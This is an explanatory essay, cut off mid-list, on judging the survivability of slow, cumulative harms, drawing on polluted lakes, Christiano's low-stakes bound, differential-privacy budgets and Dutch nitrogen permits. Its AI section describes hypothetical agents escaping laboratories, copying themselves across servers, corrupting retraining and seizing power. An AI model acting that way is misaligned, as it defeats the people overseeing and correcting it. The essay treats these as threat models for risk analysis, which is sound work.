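# Judging Survivability When Harms Are Diffuse, Delayed and Cumulative

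## What it means to survive a slow harm

A survivability criterion is a rule for judging actions whose consequences nobody can fully foresee. Under this rule, an action is acceptable only if the people affected could still notice the error, correct it and carry on if the action proved wrong. The error is easy to notice when it causes an explosion. When a store of ammonium nitrate fertiliser blew up in the port of Beirut in August 2020, the whole city knew within seconds that something had gone wrong, and where. Nobody needed a survey to find the error, although finding it did not guarantee that anyone would correct it.

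Rain washes some of the fertiliser from the fields around a lake into the water. A housing development adds a sewage outfall, a factory adds another, and a new highway adds run-off. The nutrients feed algae, the algae die and rot, the rotting uses up the oxygen, and after some years the fish are gone. In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, Odum (1982) observed that hardly anybody chooses such an outcome on purpose. It is hard to say on which day the people around the lake should have noticed an error, or which outfall was the error.

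The same difficulty comes up wherever harm happens a little at a time, including fisheries, public health, the slow weakening of courts and the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI).

### A word with several definitions

Survivability has no single agreed definition, even among engineers, who use the word mostly for military equipment and computer networks. Westmark's 2004 paper *A Definition For Information System Survivability* summarises "the standard or lack of standard methods" for defining and computing it. Wilson's *Cyber Survivability* gives the military sense, which is the ability to remain mission capable after a single engagement. *Survivability*, an entry from the engineers' professional body IEEE, covers faults as well as attacks and adds that the system must recover "within a defined timeframe". *A review of definitions and measures of system resilience* lists survivability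 among several concepts that overlap with resilience, including robustness and fault tolerance.

The wording "notice, correct and carry on" stays fairly close to this engineering tradition. Route Fifty's *Security's goal is to protect the mission, expert says* (2000) reports that the security specialist Richard Pethia similarly wanted systems that resist attacks, recognise them and allow restoration afterwards. But engineers generally have in mind an event, such as a hit on an aircraft or a network breach, from which they can start measuring time. The harm to the lake has no such starting event, so nobody can say when the defined timeframe begins or which earlier state of the water counts as full recovery.

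### Two arguments about AI

In the AI debate, the criterion comes from two arguments about alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists and a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, made one of them in a list of dangers he published in June 2022. He wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" with a system intelligent enough to kill everyone, because failure would leave nobody to try again. Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, but once the dangerous ones are running, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Yudkowsky thinks most of the lethality comes from this inability to learn from failure and try again. With unlimited retries, he expects that people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

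The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied that the phrase covers too much. Anyone who drinks bottled water makes a critical try on the assumption that it isn't poisoned, but nobody worries about this because the assumption is almost certainly true. The lack of a second try is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely, which depends on how much people can learn in safer settings first.

Carlsmith then distinguished several ways AI systems could overpower humanity. One system might do it alone, several might coordinate, or many might seize power without coordinating, over a short period or a long one. He illustrates the uncoordinated case with an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across servers in one country, and another that does the same elsewhere some time later. A gap of six months between the escapes helps humanity, since people may have regained full control before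 the second agent starts to spread. But a longer period also gives more separate failures time to accumulate, which is why some writers speak of accumulative AI risk.

Yudkowsky has since answered critics who find gradualness reassuring. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest one unit after another, and France still had no time to build new defences between arrivals. A country can permanently lose a war even if it could have survived losing most of the battles in it. Much of this disagreement seems to depend on speed. Carlsmith's gap is reassuring only if people correct failures faster than new ones arrive. Whether they do depends on the particular systems and institutions, so no general argument about first tries will settle it.

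Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested that researchers begin with "low-stakes" settings, where no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts. The period is long compared with the latency, which is the time (or number of decisions) between an error and its correction. If the system starts to behave badly, people collect new data and retrain it, and its behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens. Christiano's formula for this multiplies the harm that one decision can do by the latency.

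Christiano did not think a low-stakes setting was safe. He argued that even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, AI could do enormous damage if people could not understand what each piece was doing. Low stakes give people time to correct bad decisions, but that time is of little use if they cannot tell which decisions are bad.

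Yudkowsky requires that a failure leave somebody able to try again, and Christiano gives a condition under which errors do little damage. The lake appears to meet both, since nobody dies and no single outfall does much harm, but the lake still dies.

### Diffuse, delayed and cumulative harm

"Slow harm" is a loose name for properties that often occur together and that a judge does well to keep apart.

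A diffuse harm spreads so thinly over people or places that no single victim or source stands out. One of Odum's examples is the air of the Los Angeles basin, which got worse through the 1940s and 1950s as thousands of families and firms each decided to add one more car or factory. Anyone could see the haze, but no one could see the difference made by a single car or factory. So people could not notice the harm in the sense the criterion requires, which means tracing the trouble to some act they could have done differently.

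A delayed harm appears well after the act that caused it. A shipyard worker who breathes asbestos fibres may develop mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, decades later. A delayed harm need not be diffuse, since the people who fall ill may all have worked in the same few trades. The delay makes the error hard to correct in time. Before doctors recognise the disease, many more workers have inhaled the fibres, and a ban does nothing for them. The harm to these workers is called committed harm, because someone has already caused it although it is not yet visible.

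Delay also makes technology hard to regulate, a problem the historian of science David Collingridge framed as a dilemma. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people know too little about the harms of a young technology to regulate it well. The harms become evident only as the technology spreads and becomes embedded in social and economic life, and by then it is hard to control.

A cumulative harm adds up or compounds over many acts. Odum writes that green turtles lost their nesting beaches one by one, and their numbers fell in parallel. People may notice every loss as it happens. Fishermen kept taking one more turtle although the species was known to be threatened. Each act reduces the ability to carry on because it draws on the same stock (the quantity that builds up or runs down), and in this case recovery depends on that stock too. A population with many beaches can lose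 one and breed on the rest. Losing the second-to-last beach looks the same to the developer, but it leaves the turtles with only one place to nest.

The types of harm do not match the parts of the criterion perfectly. Delay also makes a harm harder to notice, and a harm diffuse enough to escape notice will usually have time to accumulate. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Los Angeles could have learned a good deal about its smog from more air monitors, but monitoring cannot remove fibres that are already in a person's lungs.

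### The large choice that nobody faced

The economist Alfred E. Kahn gave the cumulative problem its best-known name in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966). His example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells it, the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. The remaining passengers did not bring in enough money to sustain the railway, and the company shut the line in May 1959. Commuters were dismayed, even though they had mostly been travelling some other way.

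Part of Kahn's point is that if a hundred consumers each choose x, the market delivers X, a hundred times x, yet "it is not necessarily true that those same consumers would have voted" for X if asked. Each trip by car was also a small vote against having a train at all. No traveller had reason to see it that way, since one ticket made no difference to whether the line stayed open, and each assumed the train would be there next time.

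As a test, Kahn proposed asking each resident how much they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If they would have pledged more than they actually spent on it, the closure was to that extent a market failure.

The evidence that Ithaca's residents would have paid to keep their train is rather thin. Kahn relied on introspection and found that he would have paid. When Odum retold the story in 1982, he stated flatly that most of the inhabitants would have preferred to keep the train. This matters for the criterion because small choices add up to an error only if the people who made them would have rejected the total, and Ithaca never voted on it.

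Odum's cases have the same gap, although the losses are far larger than the loss of one railway line. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland through hundreds of decisions about small tracts, though nobody planned that outcome. Odum thinks the public would probably have supported preservation, which is plausible but still a guess.

In one respect the marshes are a worse case than the train, because the railway company at least decided whether to keep the line or close it, while no office ever had to decide the fate of the marshes. The same is true of the Everglades, the great wetland of southern Florida, where people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water one at a time. Less surface water reached the national park each year, droughts became more severe, and unnaturally hot fires did more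 damage. Odum could not see how anyone would reverse the decline.

He did offer reasons why this keeps happening. A planner can decide on a single tract of land much more easily than make policy for a region. National agencies ought to set limits for everyone below them, but they get caught up in their own procedures and leave the decisions to lower levels by default. Scientists win grants and tenure by solving small problems. Drawing on Kahn, the teaching site Living Economics similarly argues that markets offer consumers small decisions, while only a government can offer voters the big ones, and that it often fails to offer the right ones.

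Odum's remedy is for scientists, planners and politicians to take a more holistic view. This is the weakest part of his paper. An official considering an application for one more outfall could take that view and still have no numerical threshold for refusing it.

### What has to survive

Even if the official had her number, she would still need to know what it protects. People who call a harm survivable may mean that individuals, a population or a particular system can survive it. They may also mean that recovery capacity survives, which includes the people, knowledge, institutions and resources needed to notice and repair damage.

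Yudkowsky means the survival of the population, in the barest sense. In the list on the MIRI site, he says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than one billion people, and "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He sets such a low standard because he thinks people are on course to fail even that. A health inspector could not license a factory on those terms, because an inspector has to answer for individuals. Pethia told Route Fifty that the mission must survive, "not any individual component, not even the system". A bank could lose every machine in a building and still pass his test if the payments went through.

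Recovery capacity is the easiest of these to overlook because it can disappear while everything else appears to be in order. In November 1982, NASA engineers sent a software update to maintain the ageing battery of Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Another update would have fixed the error, but the engineers no longer had any way to send one, and they never regained contact.

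In the lake example, if nobody dies of the algae and the town keeps growing, someone who counts individuals or the population will judge the outfalls survivable. Someone who counts the lake as a system, including its fish and the people who lived by catching them, will not. If survival means keeping the capacity to recover, the answer depends largely on things outside the water: whether anyone still samples it, whether the records go back far enough to show what a healthy lake looked like, and whether some authority can stop the outfalls.

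Of these senses, recovery capacity is closest to the wording of the criterion, since people need instruments, records and authority to notice and correct anything. But it is too lenient on its own. A country with excellent hospitals and honest inspectors could poison a few of its citizens every year without losing any of its capacity to recover. So a judge has to name what must survive before looking at the evidence. Otherwise the official who approved the outfalls will judge survival by the number of people and the fisherman by the number of fish, and both will say they applied the criterion.

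The remaining questions are the same for a fishing quota as for a software release: what did the rules limit, what built up, how long was the delay, who could see the buildup, and what could still be undone? Around the lake, the rules limited at most the discharge from each outfall, while nutrients built up in the water and in the mud on the bottom. Years passed between the early outfalls and the dead fish. Someone who sampled the whole lake year after year could have seen the buildup, but probably none of the people who approved an outfall could. The outfalls could in principle still be closed, but the mud can go on releasing phosphorus, one of the nutrients, for years after the last pipe closes.

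## When a limit on each decision also limits the total

Every outfall around the lake could have met a limit on its own discharge while the total had no limit. Whether that matters depends mainly on the number of decisions, the latency and the recovery rate, all of which the individual limit leaves out.

Christiano's low-stakes goal is a good place to start, because it puts a ceiling on the total as well as on the harm done between an error and its correction. If an AI system makes T decisions, its total loss compared with a well-aligned system should stay within

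O(ρk√T)

Here ρ (rho) is the most harm any one decision can do, and k is the latency, counted in decisions. The O means "at most some constant times", and that constant is 1 in the examples below.

### The formula with numbers

Suppose that each decision can destroy at most a millionth of everything at stake, and that the system makes a million decisions. If people correct errors after 100 decisions, the total loss is at most 0.000001 × 100 × √1,000,000 = 0.1, or 10%. If correction takes 1,000 decisions, with the same limit on each decision, the calculation gives 100%, which no longer limits the total loss because nobody can lose more than everything. Without any correction, a million losses of a millionth each can also add up to everything.

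The square root comes from online learning, the mathematics of making decisions one after another while learning from the results. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) introduces the field with a guessing game. In each round, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1, an adversary reveals the true number, and the player's loss is the squared difference. The player's regret is their total loss minus the total loss from making the best single guess, chosen in hindsight, in every round. A good strategy keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

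In the example with a latency of 100, the average loss per decision is at most a tenth of what ρ permits, but only because learning makes later decisions better than earlier ones. The square-root limit on total loss therefore doesn't apply when officials approve the thousandth outfall by the same reasoning as the first.

Christiano's formula penalizes delay more than necessary. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits regret into one part due to learning and another due to delay, and the second grows with the square root of the sum of all the delays. If feedback on each of T decisions arrives k steps late, the delays add up to kT, so this part grows with √(kT) instead of k√T. In the example, the 10% becomes 1% and the empty guarantee becomes about 3.2%. The guarantee is now empty only at a delay of a million decisions, when nobody learns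 anything until the end.

The square root still grows with the number of decisions. Christiano says the loss becomes relatively small if people use the system for long enough. That is true if the value at stake also grows with the number of decisions, but a lake, for example, doesn't get bigger as more people build beside it. If the stake is fixed and the latency is 100, Christiano's formula reaches 100% at a hundred million decisions, and the tighter formula does so at ten billion.

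The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The bound ρ covers all the later consequences of a decision, and it holds in whatever condition the earlier decisions have left things. Filling in the last marsh must do no more harm than ρ allows, even if the first did almost none.
- People can score the harm of each decision correctly. Christiano assumes a perfect objective at this point, and concedes that nobody can compute one, partly because some consequences take years to show.
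- Correction really does arrive within k decisions, and the AI systems can't corrupt the retraining or seize resources in the meantime.
- The learning problem is convex, which means roughly that it looks like one bowl with no separate dips to get stuck in. The training of neural networks isn't like this. Christiano expects a similar result to hold for them but has no proof.

The lake fails on the second of these. An AI system would too if it did its damage "in a thousand tiny pieces", as Christiano put it, and people couldn't follow any of them. Each decision may then do only a tiny amount of harm, but the latency has no end because nobody ever identifies an error to correct.

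Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, tried to describe a setting where the low-stakes assumptions could plausibly hold. In a safety case, developers set out step by step, with evidence, why they believe a particular use of a system won't cause unacceptable harm. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours at a time, then sends back something like a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre, and developers keep training the agent throughout. The reset limits how far one small action can build on another, but it can't undo anything people have since done because of a bad paper. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument from the sketch.

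### A stock with repair

Christiano's formula has no term for damage that heals. Marsh plants grow back and conservation workers replant them, so a model of a wetland needs one. The simplest version is

S(t+1) = (1 − r) × S(t) + inflow

where S(t) is the damage at the end of year t, r is the recovery rate, and the inflow is the damage that new decisions add during the year. Suppose an authority approves 1,000 projects a year, each of which damages 0.01% of the wetland. The inflow is then 10 percentage points a year, and the damage levels off once yearly repair equals yearly inflow, at inflow ÷ r.

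If half the accumulated damage heals each year, it levels off at 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20%. If only 5% heals, the formula gives 200%, so the wetland disappears before the damage can level off. Damage passes 50% in the sixth year, and nothing remains by the end of the fourteenth.

| End of year | Damage if 50% heals yearly | Damage if 5% heals yearly | Damage if healing drops from 50% to 5% once damage passes 18% |
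|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 28.5% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 53.0% | 36.4% |
| 7 | 19.8% | 60.3% | 44.6% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 67.3% | 52.4% |

The wetland in the final column has a tipping level, an amount of damage beyond which recovery stalls. For four years it looks like the healthy wetland, and an inspector who plotted the figures would see the curve flattening out just below 20%. By the eighth year more than half of the wetland has gone, even though no project did more than the permitted 0.01% of damage.

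The long-run level of harm is the harm per decision times the number of decisions a year, divided by the recovery rate. A permit rule that caps only the harm per project controls one of these three numbers. If the authority halves the damage it allows per project and then approves twice as many projects, the wetland is no better off.

A cumulative budget starts with a limit on total damage and works back to how much can be added each year. If the authority wants damage to stay below 20% and only 5% of it heals each year, it can allow one point of new damage a year, or 100 projects instead of 1,000. To work that out, it has to know the recovery rate, which is probably the hardest of the three to measure. After one year the fast-healing and slow-healing wetlands both show 10% damage, and after two they differ by only 4.5 points, which a rough survey could easily miss.

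### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Some errors go in both directions, as when a surveyor overestimates one plot and underestimates the next. If each of 10,000 decisions is off by 0.01% of the whole, up or down with equal chance and independently of the others, most of the errors cancel. The typical total error grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so it is about 0.01% × 100 = 1%. If all the errors go the same way, the total is 0.01% × 10,000 = 100%.

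Real errors are usually partly random and partly systematic, and over enough decisions the systematic part dominates. Suppose each decision also leans towards harm by 0.0001%, a hundredth of the random miss. After 10,000 decisions, chance and the lean have each contributed about 1%. After a million, chance has contributed about 10% and the lean 100%.

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, use a result called Azuma's inequality that contains both parts. Take N steps, none larger than α, where the expected size of each step is at most β whatever has happened before it. The probability that their sum exceeds

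Nβ + z√N × α

is at most e^(−z²/2), for any positive z. With 10,000 steps of at most 0.01%, no lean and z = 3, the total exceeds 3% with a probability of at most about 1.1%. The steps need not be independent of each other. But nobody may be able to look at the history so far and predict that the next step will do more harm on average than β.

Shared causes often break that condition. Suppose 10,000 officials use the same badly designed form, and it gives every pair of their errors a correlation of just 0.01. The typical total rises from 1% to about 10%. Copies of one AI model share its faults in a similar way, so a thousand copies may not amount to a thousand separate judgements. (A chain of steps that must all succeed needs a different calculation, because a single failure can spoil the result.)

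Chance helps even less with pollution, because outfalls only add nutrients to the lake. None of the harm cancels out, so the total grows in proportion to the number of outfalls.

### Harm already on its way

So far the damage has been visible as soon as it happened. Suppose instead that it takes ten years to appear, that new decisions add five percentage points a year, and that nothing heals. People first notice when the visible damage reaches 10%, all of it from decisions at least ten years old. Later decisions have added another 10 × 5 = 50 points, so the total damage is already 60%. Even if everyone stopped then, the visible damage would keep rising over the next ten years until it reached 60%.

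The 50 points are committed harm, which equals the yearly inflow times the delay. If a government debates a ban for five more years, the total reaches 85%.

Better instruments reduce the total only modestly. If people had noticed the damage at 1% instead of 10%, the total would still have been 51%. To keep it under 40%, they would have had to stop eight years after the first decision, two years before any damage was visible. Lowering the inflow helps much more. At one point a year, with the same ten-year delay, the total is 20% when people notice the damage at 10%.

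A judge reading the k in Christiano's formula should therefore include the time a harm takes to show in the latency. If a laboratory can retrain a model in a week but the harm takes ten years to show, the latency is ten years and a week, though the laboratory may think of it as a week.

### Privacy, where the failure is a theorem

People can dispute almost every number in the lake example, including what counts as damage. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing any individual's data, is much less open to dispute. It sets an exact bound on the privacy loss from each publication, and mathematicians have proved how these bounds add up.

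A statistician who follows the standard adds random noise to each answer. Let x and y be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that produces the answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

This means one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.01 the factor is about 1.01, so a single answer reveals almost nothing about anyone. A looser version adds a small δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare exceptions.

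Answers that are harmless on their own can do harm when combined. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and can see how many employees are having treatment for cancer. A single count doesn't identify anyone, but if the count goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is having treatment for cancer.

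Noise makes that guess unreliable, but someone who asks often enough can average the noise away. The simplest rule for the total is basic composition, which adds the epsilons. When the answers are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the factors e^ε also multiply and their exponents add. For 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01, the total is 100. The guarantee then permits a factor of e^100, a 44-digit number, which is too large to protect anyone.

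Steinke proves that nobody can improve on this sum if the guarantee has to hold for every conceivable outcome. In his worst case, however, the noise must fall the same way in every answer, and for 10,000 answers the probability of that is one in 2^10,000. If the statistician accepts a small probability δ that the bound fails, Dwork and Roth give a much better total, called advanced composition:

ε√(2N ln(1/δ)) + Nε(e^ε − 1)

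With N = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first part is about 5.26 and the second about 1.01, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 100. That is a big improvement, but the answers together still permit a factor of about 500, although each permitted a factor of only 1.01.

The two parts are again a random error, which grows with √N, and a systematic error, which grows with N. The systematic part overtakes the random one after about 270,000 queries, and at a million queries the total is about 153. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) worked out exactly how fast privacy degrades over repeated queries and constructed mechanisms that degrade at that rate, so the loss isn't just a product of cautious proofs.

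### Spending a privacy budget

The practical answer is a privacy budget, which is a cumulative budget in the strict sense. Steinke compares it to money. The designer fixes the total first and divides it among the uses, so more accuracy for one table means less for the others.

Dwork and Roth work backwards from a limit on the total privacy loss of Bob, who appears in 10,000 databases over his lifetime. His total loss will, with near certainty, stay within 1 if each database uses an ε of at most 1/801. The database operators don't need to know about each other. But somebody has to pick the figure of 10,000 in advance, and if Bob appears in a million databases, the limit of 1/801 no longer protects him as intended.

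When Apple brought differential privacy to its Mac software in 2016, it limited the privacy loss on each item but not the lifetime total. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, reverse-engineered the software and found a loss of 1 or 2 per item and up to 16 a day across four uses. Because the allowance renewed every day, the permitted loss could reach 16 × 365 = 5,840 after a year. Apple said it periodically deleted the data from its server, which may well have helped in practice, but the composition theorems don't account for deletion.

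Any system that runs indefinitely has a version of Apple's problem. *Temporally Discounted Differential Privacy for Evolving Datasets on an Infinite Horizon* (2019) finds that keeping to a fixed budget indefinitely may require adding more and more noise, until the answers are useless. It proposes discounting old privacy losses, on the grounds that old information stops being relevant. The discount works like the wetland's recovery rate. Whether it is justified depends on the information, since a home address goes out of date when someone moves, while a record of an inherited disease stays relevant.

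A budget also has to withstand pressure from the people who want to spend it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) explains that the early trial releases for the 2020 census used a privacy-loss budget (ε) of 4.0 for data on persons and 0.5 for housing, and that the next one used 10.3 and 1.9. The Bureau had expected to go higher than the early figures. Data users then asked for better accuracy on race, small places and tribal areas, and the Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) announced a final total of 19.61.

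At that value the permitted factor is over 300 million. This is a worst case and doesn't mean the census exposed anybody. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) says only that the protection people actually get at such high values is "harder to know". Still, the total more than quadrupled between the early trials and the final release, and each increase had a respectable reason.

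Who holds the budget also matters. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a planned web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases. The draft gave each advertiser a separate budget in every browser. They proved that these separate guarantees fail even when the advertisers don't collude, and that the failure can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. One cause is that a shoe shop's earlier results affect its bids for advertising space. Those bids affect what people see, and therefore what a hat shop measures later.

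Tholoniat and colleagues therefore recommended one budget across all advertisers. But an attacker could set up many fake sites and use up a shared budget before honest advertisers got to it, so the researchers also tied spending to real users' actions. The draft standard has since adopted their method.

Even a well-kept budget limits only the harm that someone counts against it. Dwork and Roth describe a smoker whose insurance premiums rise because a medical study found that smoking causes cancer. The study would have reached the same conclusion without his data, so the increase doesn't count as a loss of his privacy, even though he still pays it.

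### When a per-decision bound is enough

A limit on each decision also limits the total when something else limits the number of decisions. If a lake has room for only twenty outfalls and none can ever do more than 1% damage, the total can't pass 20%, even if nobody keeps a running count. A limit on each decision is also enough when the damage clears before the next decision adds to it. A noise limit on each lorry works this way because the noise stops once the lorry has passed.

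In other cases a judge has to work out how much damage there will be by the time people notice it and stop:

damage when people notice + (harm per decision × decisions per year × years of delay)

The delay includes both the time before the harm shows and the time it takes to stop. The total damage has to stay below the tipping level, or below a lower ceiling if the judge has chosen one. Suppose 1,000 decisions a year each do 0.01% damage, which adds up to 10% a year, and the alarm goes off at 5%. With a total delay of three years, the damage reaches 5% + 30% = 35%, which is survivable if the tipping level is 50%. With a delay of eleven years, the damage reaches 115% under the same limit on each decision.

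This sum is cautious because it leaves out repair. A judge may count on repair only with evidence that the recovery rate does not fall as damage accumulates. The sum also assumes that a decision does no more harm to a damaged system than to a healthy one, and that someone counts the decisions of every office together. The smaller total for random errors applies only if the errors fall in both directions.

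If the delay is unknown, the judge can't do the sum. A cumulative budget still works, because an authority counts each decision against it when approving it, without waiting for the harm to appear. But the authority needs a believable figure for the most harm each decision can do.

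## Dutch nitrogen permits: small deposits on land already overloaded

In 2015 the Netherlands set up a cumulative budget for nitrogen. Each nature reserve had a fixed allowance, and officials used software to calculate how much each new farm or road would add. Four years later the country's highest administrative court stopped officials from granting permits under the scheme. Although officials could estimate the harm from each project, most reserves already had too much nitrogen when the scheme began, and the permits relied on reductions that had not happened yet.

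### How much nitrogen a bog can take

Manure gives off ammonia, and engines give off nitrogen oxides. The wind carries both, and some of the nitrogen settles on nature reserves, which is called nitrogen deposition. Nitrogen fertilises a wheat field, but the plants of a raised bog are adapted to very little of it, and when more arrives, grasses and other fast-growing plants crowd them out.

Scientists have estimated a critical load for each type of habitat, the yearly deposition below which they expect no significant harm even in the long term. For an active raised bog, Kokott (2018), in *Cooperatie Mobilisation for the Environment and Vereniging Leefmilieu*, gives 7 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year. (As an Advocate General, Juliane Kokott advised the judges of the European Union's Court of Justice on how to decide cases.) Dutch officials count nitrogen in moles, which weigh 14 grams each,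 so 7 kg is 500 mol.

A critical load limits the nitrogen deposited each year, but the nitrogen already in the soil matters too. Kokott thought that habitats with a long history of overload probably hold a reserve that must be removed first, and that until then they may tolerate even less deposition than the critical load. Wardens can remove some of the reserve by mowing and carting away the clippings, or by stripping off soil. In the stock-and-repair model, the critical load limits the inflow and mowing raises the recovery rate.

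When the case reached Kokott, 118 of the 162 Dutch sites in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected areas, were receiving more nitrogen than their sensitive habitats could tolerate. Most of the nitrogen came from farming. The Netherlands was not unusual, since the European Environment Agency had found an overload at 73% of all Natura 2000 sites in 2010.

### The test of effects in combination

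The official beside the lake could approve one more outfall without considering the others, but Article 6(3) of the EU's Habitats Directive of 1992 prevents Dutch officials from treating a farm near a bog that way. The article applies to any project likely to affect a protected site significantly, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". The authorities must assess the project's effects on the site, and may approve it only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will keep the features for which it is protected.

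Under an exception in Article 6(4), a government may approve a harmful project for overriding reasons of public interest, but only if there is no alternative and the government compensates for the damage elsewhere in the network.

The words "in combination" mean that if fifty officials each assess one farm, each official has to know about the other forty-nine farms, as well as traffic, factories and households. Kokott expected such assessments to miss sources or contradict one another, especially when officials carried them out in parallel. She concluded that the authorities needed one overall evaluation of all the nitrogen reaching a site, and that a central plan for allocating that nitrogen was welcome in principle.

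### A budget with a brake

The Dutch plan was the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (Programmatic Approach to Nitrogen), which took effect in July 2015 and was to run until 2021. It had two aims: to restore the reserves, and to make room for new farms, roads and factories that would add nitrogen to them. What a project's owner had to do depended on the most it would deposit on any sensitive hectare:

- Up to 0.05 mol a year, the owner needed no permission at all.
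- From 0.05 to 1 mol, the owner needed no permit but in some cases had to report the project. Farmers, for instance, had to do so at least four weeks before they started.
- Above 1 mol, the owner needed a permit. If the project would increase deposition, the authority also had to allot it a share of the budget.

The programme called the budget "room for deposition" and fixed it for each site for six years. Part of the room came from cleaner stables, different feed and better ways of spreading manure, which were expected to lower ammonia emissions by about 13.4 kilotonnes a year by 2020. To be safe, the planners counted on only 6.4 kilotonnes. The programme set aside half of the expected fall in deposition for new economic activity.

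Officials could allot at most 60% of the room for permits in the first three years. The government's AERIUS software calculated the deposition from each project and tracked how much room was left. If yearly monitoring showed that nitrogen deposition was declining more slowly than planned, the authorities could add measures or shrink the nitrogen budget.

Once only 5% of the room for nitrogen deposits on a piece of land was left, the limit for small projects there dropped automatically from 1 mol to 0.05 mol. Kokott saw this as protection against "death by a thousand cuts".

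In theory, the programme was much better than a limit on each outfall, because it set a total, reserved part of it for projects too small to need a permit, and tightened the rules as the total ran out.

### What one mole amounts to

One farm in the court case wanted to keep 7,980 fattening pigs, several thousand piglets and about a thousand sows. According to the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019), the ruling that ended the programme, the farm's nitrogen deposition on the Groote Peel, a bog reserve in the south of the country, came to at most 1.05 mol per hectare a year. Only 0.24 mol of this was an increase over 2014. A pig farm of that size could therefore come very close to the limit below which nobody needed a permit.

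One mole is 0.2% of the bog's critical load. If the bog received no other nitrogen, 500 sources depositing 1 mol each would reach that load, as would 10,000 sources depositing 0.05 mol each.

But a bog among Dutch farms does receive other nitrogen. Suppose that 1,500 mol already arrives every year, three times the critical load. A new farm adds 1 mol, less than a tenth of a per cent of the total, and cleaner stables elsewhere remove 100 mol, so the bog now receives 1,401 mol. The farmer can truthfully say that deposition has fallen, but the bog still receives almost three times its critical load, and the excess is slightly larger than it would be without the farm.

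Lawyers call such a threshold *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Kokott was inclined to accept the Dutch thresholds. She noted that 0.05 and 1 mol were tiny fractions of the critical loads, and that Germany's Federal Administrative Court had accepted a much higher threshold, finding that an extra 3% of the critical load makes no significant difference to a habitat whose load is already very high. For the bog, that would be 15 mol.

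The percentages are weak evidence on their own because they leave out how many sources there are. Kokott's better argument was the 5% rule, which took that number into account. She left it to the Dutch judges to check whether anyone had proved the thresholds harmless.

### Why the programme fell

Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, one of the environmental groups that brought the case, challenged six farm permits that the province of North Brabant had granted in December 2015. The Dutch judges suspended the case and asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive allowed.

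Advocate General Kokott gave her opinion in July 2018. Such opinions do not bind the Court, and hers differed from the later judgment. She objected mainly to offsetting, arguing that removing a kilogram of nitrogen per hectare elsewhere doesn't justify adding a new one while the site as a whole is still overloaded. She also found it "difficult, if not impossible" to accept a total above the critical load.

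The Dutch government had apparently considered it politically unfeasible to meet the critical loads when it designed the programme, and had aimed to balance the benefit to nature against the burden on society. Kokott thought such a balance could be legitimate, but that it belonged under Article 6(4), which requires a government to acknowledge the damage and compensate for it. By relying on Article 6(3), the Dutch were in effect claiming that there was no damage.

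In November, the Court of Justice's *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment e.a* (2018) allowed authorities to rely on one assessment for a whole programme, and even to exempt small projects from permits on that basis. But a national court must first be satisfied that the assessment shows, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that none of the sites will be harmed. The authorities may count the benefits of future measures only if those benefits are already certain when they make the assessment. The Court's formal answers did not make the critical load a ceiling on deposits.

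The Court of Justice also considered a separate exemption for grazing cattle and spreading manure. The Dutch provinces had defended it by arguing that these activities would not increase deposition on average. The court replied that an average cannot guarantee that any particular site is safe, since one farmer may spread more manure right beside a bog while others far away spread less.

It did not strike down the programme. That decision fell to the Raad van State, or Council of State, which has one division that acts as the highest administrative court and another that advises the government. On 29 May 2019 the judges ruled that the assessment behind the programme did not meet the standard, for several connected reasons:

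- Officials had counted restoration work that nobody had yet carried out, or whose benefits nobody could predict with certainty.
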